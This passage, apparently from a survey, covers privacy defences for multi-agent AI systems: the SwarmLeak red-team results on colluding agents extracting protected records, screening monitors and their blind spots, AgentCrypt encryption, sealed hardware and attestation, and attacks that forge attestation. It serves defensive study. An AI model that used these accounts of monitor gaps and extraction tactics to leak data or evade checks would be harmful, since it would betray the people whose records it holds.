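A participant who wants someone else's number can ask for it, alone or together with other participants. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking together works better, using 24 invented workplace group chats. In each chat, one agent could look up a confidential record, such as a patient's, and had instructions never to post any of five protected details from it. Other agents posed as colleagues and tried to get those details.

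Half of the runs used one questioner, and the other half used four who could plan in a private channel, with another agent deciding who spoke next. Each side could use 200,000 tokens, including private planning. All the questioners ran on GLM 5.2, partly because other models often refused the role. Farajidizaji and colleagues tried seven conversational strategies in every chat, which gave 168 runs for each combination of model and number of questioners. A run ended at the first leak or when the tokens ran out.

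| Model holding the record | Runs with a leak, one questioner | Runs with a leak, four questioners | Average share of details leaked, one questioner | Average share of details leaked, four questioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
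| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four questioners did no better than one against any model, and the choice of model mattered far more than the number of questioners. But the four shared a single question limit. In real life, four colluding participants could each have their own limit and ask four times as many questions, which Farajidizaji and colleagues did not test. They also did not test participants who each obtain a harmless answer and then combine the answers. Their questioners were not allowed to invent emergencies or claim authority they didn't have, but a real attacker could do both.

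The low leak rates are encouraging but don't show that the models are safe. GLM 5.2 leaked once in 168 runs with one questioner. If that rate held, someone who could restart freely would have a better than even chance of getting a leak within about 120 conversations. Muse Glimmer didn't leak in 336 runs, but its true rate could still be about 1%.

The two models also kept secrets differently. Muse Glimmer looked up protected details in only about 10% of runs, whereas GLM 5.2 did so in 64.3% of the runs with one questioner and then almost always withheld them. A coordinator that works from plain text has to read salaries to average them, so it must rely on withholding.

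### Instructions and screening

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep secrets. All five models in the group chats were given this instruction, and four leaked anyway. Qiao and colleagues tried three different instructions on their tasks. With reasoning switched off, these reduced leakage from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. With reasoning on, the most effective instruction reduced it from 81.4% to 69.8%, but task completion also fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

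Training reduced leakage more than instructions did. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on example answers that completed the task without drawing the sensitive conclusion. On 500 new tasks, the model's leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% under the best instruction.

A designer can instead add a second program that checks each of the coordinator's replies before the reader sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several defences on a smaller set of tasks, which had no attackers and were chosen because they invited disclosure. The defences included LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, which are screening models from Meta, and an output sanitizer that removes private details from the final reply.

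| Defence | Replies with a leak | Leaks in messages or memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| Output sanitizer | 1% | 31% |

Screening programs prevented leaks in replies much better than instructions did, but they did almost nothing about leaks inside the system because they check only the final text. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter that also covered messages and memory. In 120 tasks, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The filter masked every private detail not on a channel's list of allowed details, so somebody had to know in advance what each agent would need. In a separate set of 50 tasks, the researchers forbade agents to share any sensitive data, and the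 agents completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks.

Simple pattern searches screen poorly for leaks. They can find an account number, but 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected were paraphrases, such as a remark that a balance exceeds a certain sum. Recognising paraphrases takes a language model, which also makes mistakes. Karthikeyan and colleagues placed a screening agent in front of a database agent and found that it reliably blocked one person's requests for another's data but let through questions about who had the highest or lowest score, although its instructions listed these as violations.

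### Dividing the work and restricting the reply

A screening model still has to catch a secret the coordinator already knows. Another approach divides the work among agents so that the one writing the reply never learns the secret, or at least knows which parts are private. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues) tested this on meeting summaries. Three people discuss a secret about a fourth, along with matters everyone should know. The fourth then joins, and the system has to write a summary for all four.

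In Li and colleagues' three-agent version, one agent lists what happened in the meeting, another marks each item as private or public, and a third writes the summary. They varied whether the third agent received labeled private items as well as the public ones or only the public ones, and whether it could also read the full transcript. For each model, the table compares the arrangement that made the fewest errors with a single agent, with and without instructions to follow the same steps in order.

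| Model | Arrangement | Leaked the secret | Left out public information | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | Single agent, step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | Three agents; writer gets labelled items, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Single agent | 29.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Single agent, step by step | 3.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
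| Llama 3.1 70B | Three agents; writer gets public items and transcript | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

For GPT-4o, the single agent that worked step by step leaked less than the three agents but left out about a third of the public information. Dividing the work therefore helped mostly by keeping more of the public information while still leaking fairly little. The advantage did not come from hiding the secret from the writer, since the best writer for Llama could still read the transcript.

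Withholding material from the writer had mixed results. In a two-agent version with Llama, the writer saw only public items and leaked in 0.5% of cases, but it omitted public information in 47.0%. With GPT-4o and three agents, a writer that received only public items leaked more often than one that received everything with labels (15.0% against 5.0% when both had the transcript), possibly because no later step flags a secret that the checking agent has mistakenly marked as public. The margins of error for the GPT-4o comparison are wide, and both models are from 2024.

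In *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) place a filter agent on a trusted server. Each agent describes its job to the filter, which passes on only the parts of a user's profile that the job requires. If an agent needs more, such as a home address for a delivery, the system asks the user for permission. Shi and colleagues report privacy protection of up to 97.62% in tests with 25 invented profiles. However, the filter reads every profile and can access the other agents' memories, so participants who distrust a central coordinator have the same reason to distrust the filter.

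A stricter option is to limit the coordinator to a fixed reply format. The surrounding software could accept only a whole number from 0 to 999, or one of 16 time slots, and discard anything else. This removes the explanation, including any remarks about unusually high salaries. None of the studies above tested this option, but a rough calculation shows how much a reply could still leak. A choice among 16 slots conveys at most four bits of information, since 2⁴ is 16. A number from 0 to 999 can convey nearly ten bits, which is enough for a whole salary, so a participant who tricked the coordinator into returning 104 instead of 70 would get past the format check. Even a coordinator that could only answer yes or no would reveal any number in that range after ten well-chosen questions. A fixed reply format also doesn't prevent leaks through messages, tools or logs.

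### Encrypting every result for those entitled to it

All of these defences except the fixed format depend at some point on a program recognising what is private. Karthikeyan and colleagues, most of them at J.P. Morgan's AI research group, designed AgentCrypt so that privacy would not depend on the model's behaviour. Their security analysis assumes that an attacker can steer everything the model produces. A wrapper, an ordinary deterministic program around the model, protects private data by tracking what goes in and controlling what comes out.

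Before any agent runs, somebody attaches a policy to every cell of the database, stating who may read it. In the sample employee database, everyone may see names and job titles, only the employee may see attendance, and only the employee and the managers above them may see pay. The system then encrypts each cell with identity-based encryption, which lets any text serve as a public key, and uses the cell's policy as that key. A key service gives the matching private key only to people the policy covers.

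AgentCrypt has three levels. Level 1 offers no protection and suits public information. At Level 2, an agent can look up data but not compute with it. The agent chooses which cells to fetch, and the fetching tool encrypts each one under that cell's policy before the agent receives it. Suppose Alice manages Aron and asks for his salary, but the agent confuses him with Aaron, who has a different manager. Alice receives Aaron's salary encrypted and has no key to decrypt it, so the task fails but his salary stays private.

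At Level 3, the agent may read and compute with plain-text data, and the wrapper encrypts the result. By default, only someone entitled to see every input may read the result. For example, if the agent has read three cells with three different policies, the wrapper encrypts its output under a combined policy, and the key service issues the key only to someone who satisfies all three.

The default rule guards against a leak that ordinary access checks miss. Alice is allowed to see her own salary and that of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's if Charlie doesn't. A check on the reply alone would allow either record, but which one she received would reveal whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The default rule treats the result as dependent on Charlie's salary too, so Alice can't decrypt it or find out which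 record it contains.

An unreadable reply might still reveal something through its size or timing, so the wrapper checks the output's final recipient and blocks the output if the agent has read anything that person is not allowed to see. Karthikeyan and colleagues define security by the ideal-world standard, which requires that an attacker be unable to distinguish the real system from one that returns only permitted data, whatever they make the model do.

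If the rule were applied strictly, none of the five colleagues could see their average salary, because it depends on all five salaries and each colleague may see only one. AgentCrypt therefore allows approved tools, which are fixed programs that each compute one function and attach their own policy to the result. One example computes aggregate revenue figures for authorized analysts who may not read the companies' individual records. The colleagues could approve a tool that averages salaries and lets all five read the answer. The agent would have to call the tool without reading any of the salaries itself, because if it read one, the wrapper would apply that salary's policy as well.

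Policies that follow data through a computation are a form of information-flow control. Lahjouji and Colaco found it to be the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combining harmless answers and inferences across sessions. But it can also block useful work. In the expense-report example, if only the employee may see her search history and the assistant has read it, the wrapper will hide her job search by keeping the whole report from her manager.

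Karthikeyan and colleagues tested AgentCrypt on 914 scenarios. This total counts 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of unintentional error. Agents handled 84% of the 914 correctly, and privacy held in every scenario. Correctness was above 94% for the unintentional errors but averaged about 63% in the other 338 scenarios, which covered attacks and long chains of agents. It was 10% where agents revealed context during a negotiation or similar exchange, and zero in 12 scenarios modelled on real data thefts. In these cases, encryption limited the damage from the agents' mistakes.

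The perfect privacy score follows more from the design than from the tests, which mainly check that the software works as designed. If the wrapper works and the tags are right, an agent that makes a mistake can only produce output that the wrong person cannot open. Karthikeyan and colleagues also deleted tags from ten databases and sent 120 queries for the affected cells, and the system stopped each time without returning any data.

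The guarantee has several limits:

- A wrong tag gives wrong protection. If someone marks a salary as visible to all staff, the wrapper will faithfully let all staff read it.
- The guarantee doesn't extend to output privacy, for which Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy. Someone also has to judge which tools are safe to approve, because an averaging tool that accepts a group of one simply returns a salary.
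- It protects only tagged data. A database can carry a tag on each cell, but a participant who explains a reservation price or a family problem in conversation produces untagged text. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that language models could help identify and tag such material beforehand, but then privacy again depends partly on a model's judgement.
- At Level 3, the agent normally works on unencrypted data. The encryption keeps results from the wrong participants, but it doesn't stop whoever controls the machine from reading the salaries while the agent works. Preventing that takes homomorphic encryption, which AgentCrypt offers as a slower option, or a trusted execution environment.

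## Running the coordinator in sealed hardware with restricted outputs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes the gap that AgentCrypt leaves by preventing even the machine's operator from reading the salaries while the agent works on them. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks all other software from reading it, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software a cloud company uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one computer). In benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, this protection slows language models by less than 7%. The five colleagues could therefore rent a computer from a company they don't trust and run their coordinator there, provided they can check that the computer is sealed and runs the program they agreed on.

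### Checking the program before sending a salary

Remote attestation is the procedure for this check. Suppose the colleagues have approved a short program that accepts five salaries and returns the average. Before the fifth colleague sends his 104, his computer and the TEE go through these steps:

1. When the program starts, the processor measures it by computing a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
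2. The colleague's computer sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before (a nonce).
3. The TEE signs the hash and the challenge with a secret key that the hardware protects. Careful designs also include the encryption certificate for the connection, which makes it harder to pass off a genuine signature as belonging to a different connection.
4. The colleague's computer checks the signature with the matching public key, which the chip maker vouches for. It also compares the challenge with the number it sent, and the hash with that of the approved program.
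5. If everything matches, it encrypts the salary and sends it. The program decrypts it inside the TEE.

Duddu and He write the signed statement as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The challenge prevents a replay. Without it, the operator could record a valid statement while running the honest program, switch to a dishonest program, and keep showing people the old statement.

The salary must not leave the colleague's computer before the attestation check is complete. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes software that enforces this order. It lets the computer begin an encrypted connection as usual but holds back the user's data. The software then releases the data if attestation succeeds and discards them if it fails.

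A matching hash shows that the expected program is running, not that the program is safe. Approved code that emailed every salary to the operator would still pass attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chip maker AMD's version of the technology, likewise explains that the hardware protects the environment, not the program running inside it. The colleagues can read an averaging program in a few minutes, but nobody can check a language model by reading the billions of numbers that make it up, so a sealed model needs further safeguards.

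### A language model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed a set of such safeguards in 2025. Participants agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For Yao's two millionaires, the model could be Gemma, whose weights Google publishes. The prompt is to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. Each input must be a 32-bit integer, and the only permitted outputs are those two words.

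With this fixed reply format, each millionaire learns at most one bit. The input limit also prevents participants from adding instructions for the model, since they may submit only an integer.

The environment must also meet three conditions:

- The model retains no state, so nothing from one computation can influence or leak into a later one.
- Information flows only along routes that the participants fixed in advance and can verify.
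- The model is capable enough for the task and behaves as the participants expect.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate these conditions with a hypothetical model built into its own chip. The participants X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, place it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. According to their 2025 account, however, Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics processors did not keep data in their memory confidential the way sealed CPUs do. They also couldn't guarantee that nothing remained after a computation, so operators had to isolate them and turn the power off and on.

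The millionaires don't need a model, because a cryptographic protocol can answer their question with little computation. To show when a model becomes more efficient, Shumailov and colleagues consider two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. With five age groups, each company's input is five zeros or ones, and a cryptographic protocol needs only five elementary comparisons and a sum. The protocol needs more computation as the companies add finer age groups and other attributes. A model's computation depends mainly on how much text it reads, so it grows more slowly.

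Models are most useful for tasks that start from free text. In another of their examples, several research groups want to find out whether they are working on the same question. Each submits descriptions of its projects, and the environment returns only yes or no.

A model that replaces an exact calculation can get it wrong. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on a classic problem from cryptography. They gave it 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes, each colored with three colors, and asked whether the coloring was valid, meaning that no two connected nodes had the same color. The model was right 35% of the time. When it called a coloring valid, it was correct in 83% of cases, but it recognized only 14% of the valid colorings. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the colorings were valid, so calling every coloring valid would have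 been about twice as accurate.

Current models are far more capable, so the score is out of date. Shumailov and colleagues also noticed that models wrote correct code for checking a coloring more often than they checked one correctly themselves. This suggests it would be better to have a model write a program from the participants' description and a separate sealed environment run it on their data. The five colleagues who want to average their salaries could have a model write the program, read it themselves, and never show the model a salary.

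### A working system

Duddu and He built the first implementation of the idea in 2026, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, both running in their sealed modes. Participants check signed statements for both chips. The system handles three kinds of task: answering questions about one participant's document, finding categories that several participants' private lists share, and answering questions about a private database. In an example of the second task, three participants each submit a list of drugs they prescribe. They learn that all of them prescribe anticoagulants and anti-inflammatory painkillers, but not which specific drugs the others prescribe.

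Answers like these are too varied for a list of two permitted words, so the system needs other ways to keep secrets out of them. One is to train the model against repeating a secret word for word. During training, a simulated attacker alters the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in whatever way makes it most likely to reveal the secret. The training then adjusts the model to make that less likely. In symbols, it chooses the model's parameters θ to minimize

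E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P(secret | x, q; h + δ)) ] + β · E[ KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ₀) ]

Here x is the private input, q is the question, h is the activations, and δ is the attacker's change, of size at most ε. The first term is large when the attacker can make disclosure likely. The second term measures how far the model's behavior has moved from the original, which discourages training that would damage its other abilities.

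A model trained in this way may still paraphrase the secret, so a separate language model, the monitor, compares every answer with a list of what must stay private. If the monitor finds a leak, the same kind of model rewrites the answer to remove the leak.

The time an answer takes can also leak information. Language models generate text one token at a time, so an operator who can't read an encrypted answer can still estimate its length from how long it takes. If the answer lists the categories that participants share, its length suggests how many there are. Duddu and He make the model generate a fixed number of tokens for every answer and remove the padding afterwards. But rewriting an answer adds about 29 seconds and happens only when the monitor finds a leak, so the total response time would show whether the monitor had intervened unless the system delays every answer equally.

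Database questions create a similar problem, because an observer who sees which records a program reads can guess what the question was about. The system avoids this by reading every record for every question. The observer could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval, but only 5% of the time with the full scan.

The TEE also signs hashes of the model, each private input, the answer, the monitor's verdict and any rewritten text. A participant can then confirm that the agreed model produced the answer from the inputs that everyone submitted. One hardware signature can cover many participants. With four of them, the program hashes each person's question and answer into a value, L_A to L_D, and signs only

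root = Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D))

Participant C receives L_C, L_D and the combined hash of L_A and L_B. This is enough to recompute the root and check the signature, but it doesn't reveal the other participants' answers.

The table compares each model inside a TEE with and without these protections against leaky answers. Accuracy measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A leak is an answer that reveals a secret, directly or in paraphrase, in response to a question designed to extract it.

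| Task | Model | Accuracy without protections | Accuracy with protections | Leaks without protections | Leaks with protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | Ministral 8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 3% |
| Document questions | Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 100% | 1% |
| Document questions | OLMo 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 59% | 2% |
| Shared categories | Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
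| Shared categories | Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| Shared categories | OLMo 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |
| Database questions | Ministral 8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 3% |
| Database questions | Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 99% | 3% |
| Database questions | OLMo 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 80% | 0% |

Training alone reduced the leaks to between 4% and 23%, and the monitor removed most of the rest. But training sometimes increased leakage. When questions asked Gemma to describe or spell out a secret from the database, its leakage rose from 67% to 89% after training, and the monitor then cut it to 5%. Accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

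Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, apart from about a minute to hash the model at startup. The monitor added much more. An answer about a document took two or three seconds to generate, 10 to 12 seconds with the check, and about 40 seconds if it needed rewriting. Processing several participants' questions together reduced the overhead for each. Reading the whole database is the hardest part to scale, and Duddu and He consider it impractical beyond 100,000 records.

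The low leakage rates probably understate the real leakage. Duddu and He used Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that finds personal details in text, to identify secrets, so anything it missed was neither protected nor counted. The monitor and the judge that counted paraphrased leaks were both built on Qwen3-8B, so a paraphrase that one missed could easily escape the other. In a separate check of 200 samples, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of real leaks, depending on the task and model. Duddu and He also removed questions whose correct answer contained a secret, so the tests don't show what happens when a truthful answer would reveal one.

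### Showing an invention without giving it away

A TEE can also hold a separate agent for each side of a negotiation. This could help inventors with a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in the 1960s. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay. Inventors who expect this keep their ideas to themselves.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the two sides send agents to meet inside a TEE:

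1. The inventor gives his agent the invention, and the investor gives hers a maximum budget.
2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor together.
4. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

The investor's agent can therefore examine the whole invention, but the investor receives it only if she pays. Stephenson and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs that an invention has a particular property. A buyer who relies on such proofs can't see the product, so she doesn't know which questions to ask. For example, she might obtain proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, assume it is a forklift, and discover after paying that it is an elephant.

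Their model gives the invention a value ω if the investor backs it and a smaller value α₀ω if the inventor keeps it. The agents split the gain from cooperating equally, which produces a price of

P = ω(1 + α₀)/2

If the invention is worth 100 with backing and 40 without, the price is 70, and each side is 30 better off than with no deal. Without the TEE, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps his 40. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure enough and the agents faithfully represent their principals, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price.

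Neither condition holds perfectly. An agent may offer too much, so the investor's budget caps its offers, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one calculation, the most valuable invention was worth 1 and the inventor received 60% of the value. The investor's expected profit disappeared once payment errors reached 0.4 without a cap, or 0.6 with one.

To allow for imperfect hardware, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. Suppose a breach at each provider has a probability p of detection, and a provider that is caught pays a penalty C. Collusion stops being worthwhile if the secret's value is no more than

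Φ = kC · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three providers, a penalty of $1 million and a 30% chance of detection at each, the scheme protects secrets worth up to about $5.7 million. If the chance of detection is only 1%, the limit falls to about $92,000. The scheme therefore depends heavily on break-ins leaving traces.

### Forgetting as a commitment

A program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can be built to forget what it learned in a failed negotiation, a guarantee that people can't give. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) examines how this guarantee changes how others behave.

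In one example, a customer visits the same shop on two days and would pay up to the same amount, between 0 and 1, each day. The shopkeeper doesn't know the amount and considers every value equally likely. If the shopkeeper remembers the first visit, a purchase shows that the customer values the product highly, so the shopkeeper raises the price the next day. A customer who expects this will sometimes refuse a good offer to hide how much they would pay. In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if not, earning 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who reliably forgets the first visit charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

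Forgetting helps the shopkeeper here but hurts the customer, whose average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. Guaranteed deletion makes people more willing to reveal information, but it doesn't ensure that they benefit.

Schlegel and Sun also suggest using credible forgetting to limit information to a single purpose. A buyer could tell a coordinator her reservation price for today's deal, knowing that the coordinator can't use it in the next one. But forgetting wouldn't erase what the other side inferred from the result, such as that the domain buyer was in a hurry.

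### Whether agents respond to the evidence

If an agent misjudges whether it is in a sealed environment, it may withhold information that would have led to a deal, or reveal secrets on an ordinary server. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models responded to evidence about their surroundings. Each model represented an inventor whom a buyer's agent had asked for technical details. Each handled ten inventions under four conditions, with five repetitions of each combination, for a total of 2,000 runs across all models. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

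| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

When attestation failed, every model disclosed even less than when told that there was no TEE. A successful attestation increased disclosure in seven models and reduced it in three, compared with a mere claim of a TEE. GPT-4o's median reply after a successful attestation disclosed nothing. The model may have treated the exchange as suspicious, or it may have replied about the attestation instead of the invention.

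The unsupported claim raised average disclosure by nearly half, so a dishonest operator could draw out more information by adding one paragraph to the prompt. A passing attestation is no safer if the agent sees it only as text, because an operator can fake that too. Bottazzi and Park invented their attestation results, and no agent ran in a TEE. It would be safer for each participant's own software to verify the signature before giving the agent any secrets. That would protect the inventor from a false claim, but the agent would still have to be willing to speak openly once inside the TEE.

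### What participants still have to trust

Attestation works best with models whose weights and code anyone can examine. A company that keeps its model secret can publish a hash of it, which shows that every participant is getting the same model but not how the model behaves. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that full attestation in a TEE effectively limits participants to open models and open-source software. As a partial remedy, they suggest that a public model could inspect the private code inside the TEE and report whether it violates the participants' conditions. They call this a soft guarantee because the inspecting model can make mistakes. However, attackers can freely study open models to find prompts that make them misbehave.

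According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, trusting the chip maker means assuming that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys secure, and distributes genuine certificates, and that the firmware of its security processor has no exploitable flaws. The last assumption has already failed on some chips. AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions so that participants can reject a machine with outdated firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker can use software alone to extract the root secret behind those keys from the first generation of these processors. A signature from an affected chip then no longer proves that its firmware is up to date.

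Newer chips have also been vulnerable. In November 2026, researchers published two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, on AMD's sealed virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both let a malicious host read protected data, and Mior also lets it change the data and falsify attestation reports. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the server's basic startup software. A dishonest cloud operator would control both. The researchers demonstrated the attacks only in laboratories, and AMD has issued or scheduled fixes for server chips. Participants still depend on the operator to install the fixes and on attestation to show that it has.

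Updates are less useful against someone who can open the computer. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between processor and memory. They extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines and used such keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about what software is running. The fifth colleague's computer would accept the signature as valid and send his salary to an unprotected program.

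De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*, with a device built from about $159 in parts. It sits between the processor and its memory and blocks selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The encryption in these systems keeps data secret but doesn't ensure that it is current. In the default mode of Intel's system, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and then restored the original contents, so the victim didn't notice. They also forged the attestation of a machine they controlled, even in Intel's stronger mode.

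These results weaken the case for NDAI agreements in particular. If a break-in leaves no trace, the chance of detection is close to zero, so the threat of a penalty can protect almost no value. Deletion also becomes less certain, because programs commonly erase a secret by overwriting it, and a device that discards the overwrite could leave the old, encrypted copy in memory.

The chip makers do not promise to prevent such attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, reports that after TEE.fail both Intel and AMD classed physical interference with the memory connection as out of scope. AMD planned no firmware updates, and an update could not fix the memory encryption in Intel's processors. The attacker needs physical access, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians, suppliers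 and authorities with legal powers can all obtain it. The cloud company can obtain it too. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design protects against the company as operator of the hypervisor but relies on it not to tamper with the physical machine.

Ordinary attestation doesn't identify which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research in which attackers silently redirected a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The weakness affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. An attacker might therefore need to tamper with only one machine, anywhere, and then redirect participants to it.

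*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organization owns the machine. Participants could then insist on a data center whose staff they trust not to tamper with it. Sealed hardware suits some uses better than others, depending on who runs the machine. The five colleagues can reasonably rely on a large cloud company that has little to gain from learning their salaries. An inventor should be more careful if the investor's own company runs the server, because its staff have the physical access that these attacks require.

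## Computing totals without showing anyone the numbers

Participants who use sealed hardware have to trust a chip maker and anyone who can touch the machine. If they only want a total, they can avoid trusting either by using a protocol that hides the numbers with arithmetic (comparisons and auctions need more elaborate protocols). Four such protocols can each add the five colleagues' salaries, in thousands, of 52, 61, 58, 75 and 104 to get 350. They calculate modulo 1,000 unless the text gives another modulus, which means adding or subtracting 1,000 until a number lies between 0 and 999.

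### Passing a masked total around a ring

The simplest protocol is the slip of paper described at the start. The first colleague's random number, 871, hides the salaries, and the slip shows 923, 984, 42, 117 and 221 as it goes round. However, the two people on either side of a colleague can work out that colleague's salary by comparing the numbers they saw.

Choosing the random number doesn't protect the first colleague from this. After she announces 350, the fifth colleague, who handed her 221, can subtract 350 from 221 to get −129, which is 871 modulo 1,000. This is her random number. The second colleague received 923 from her, so the two of them can subtract 871 and learn that she earns 52.

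The colleagues can fix this by splitting each salary into two random parts and running two rings in different orders. The third colleague sits between the second and fourth in the order 1-2-3-4-5, and between the first and fifth in the order 1-3-5-2-4. All four others would have to collude to get both parts of his salary, and together they could work it out from the total anyway.

If someone's computer fails while holding the slip, the ring stops. Anyone can also add a false salary without the others noticing, and the first colleague can announce any total she likes. In *Secure MPC for Analytics as a Web Application*, Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues give practical reasons why they couldn't use the ring for a wage study in Boston. Participants' computers would have had to pass data directly to each other in sequence, people would have had to keep the program running for hours or days, and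 one typing error would have forced everyone to start again.

### Splitting each salary among three servers

With additive secret sharing, the colleagues don't have to wait for each other. Each colleague splits their salary into three numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of three servers. The fifth colleague draws 381 and 227 at random, then chooses 496 as the last share so that the three add up to 1,104, which is 104 modulo 1,000. Each server adds up the shares it receives and publishes only the subtotal.

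| | Salary | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | 52 | 417 | 806 | 829 |
| Colleague 2 | 61 | 290 | 135 | 636 |
| Colleague 3 | 58 | 744 | 512 | 802 |
| Colleague 4 | 75 | 63 | 958 | 54 |
| Colleague 5 | 104 | 381 | 227 | 496 |
| Total, modulo 1,000 | 350 | 895 | 638 | 817 |

The three subtotals add up to 2,350, which is 350 modulo 1,000.

Suppose servers A and B compare their shares of the fifth colleague's salary and find that they add up to 608. If he earned 52, the missing share would be 444, and if he earned 900, it would be 292. Every salary from 0 to 999 fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely, so the two servers learn nothing about his salary. The same is true of any other pair of servers. Anyone with all three shares can add them up and get 104. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) start from this scheme in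 *Prio*, a system for collecting statistics from large numbers of phones and other devices. They point out that the scheme's secrecy doesn't depend on how much computing power the servers have.

A colleague who sends nothing is left out of the total, but if only some of a colleague's shares arrive, the total becomes meaningless. For example, if the third colleague's share never reaches server C, that server's subtotal is 15 and the three subtotals give 548. The servers therefore have to compare lists of whose shares have arrived and leave out anyone whose set is incomplete.

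If a server fails, the total is lost. Adi Shamir's threshold scheme of 1979 solves this by letting any chosen number of servers recover the result. To let any two of the three do so, the fifth colleague hides his salary in a straight line with a random slope, here 731:

f(x) = 104 + 731x, modulo 1,009

He uses 1,009 because it is prime, which makes division possible. Server A receives f(1) = 835, server B receives f(2) = 557, and server C receives f(3) = 279. Any two servers can find the line through their points and read off f(0) = 104. One server's point alone reveals nothing about the salary, because exactly one line connects that point to each possible salary. To require three servers, the colleague would use a parabola instead, and to require more, a polynomial of higher degree. The servers can still add up what they receive from different people, since the sum of several lines is a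 line whose value at 0 is the total.

The scheme that survives a server failure also lets two colluding servers read every salary, whereas additive sharing requires all three to collude. Neither scheme detects lies by itself. The fifth colleague could raise the average by 100 by sharing out 604, and with additive sharing, server C could raise it by 20 by publishing 917 instead of 817.

### Masks that cancel in the total

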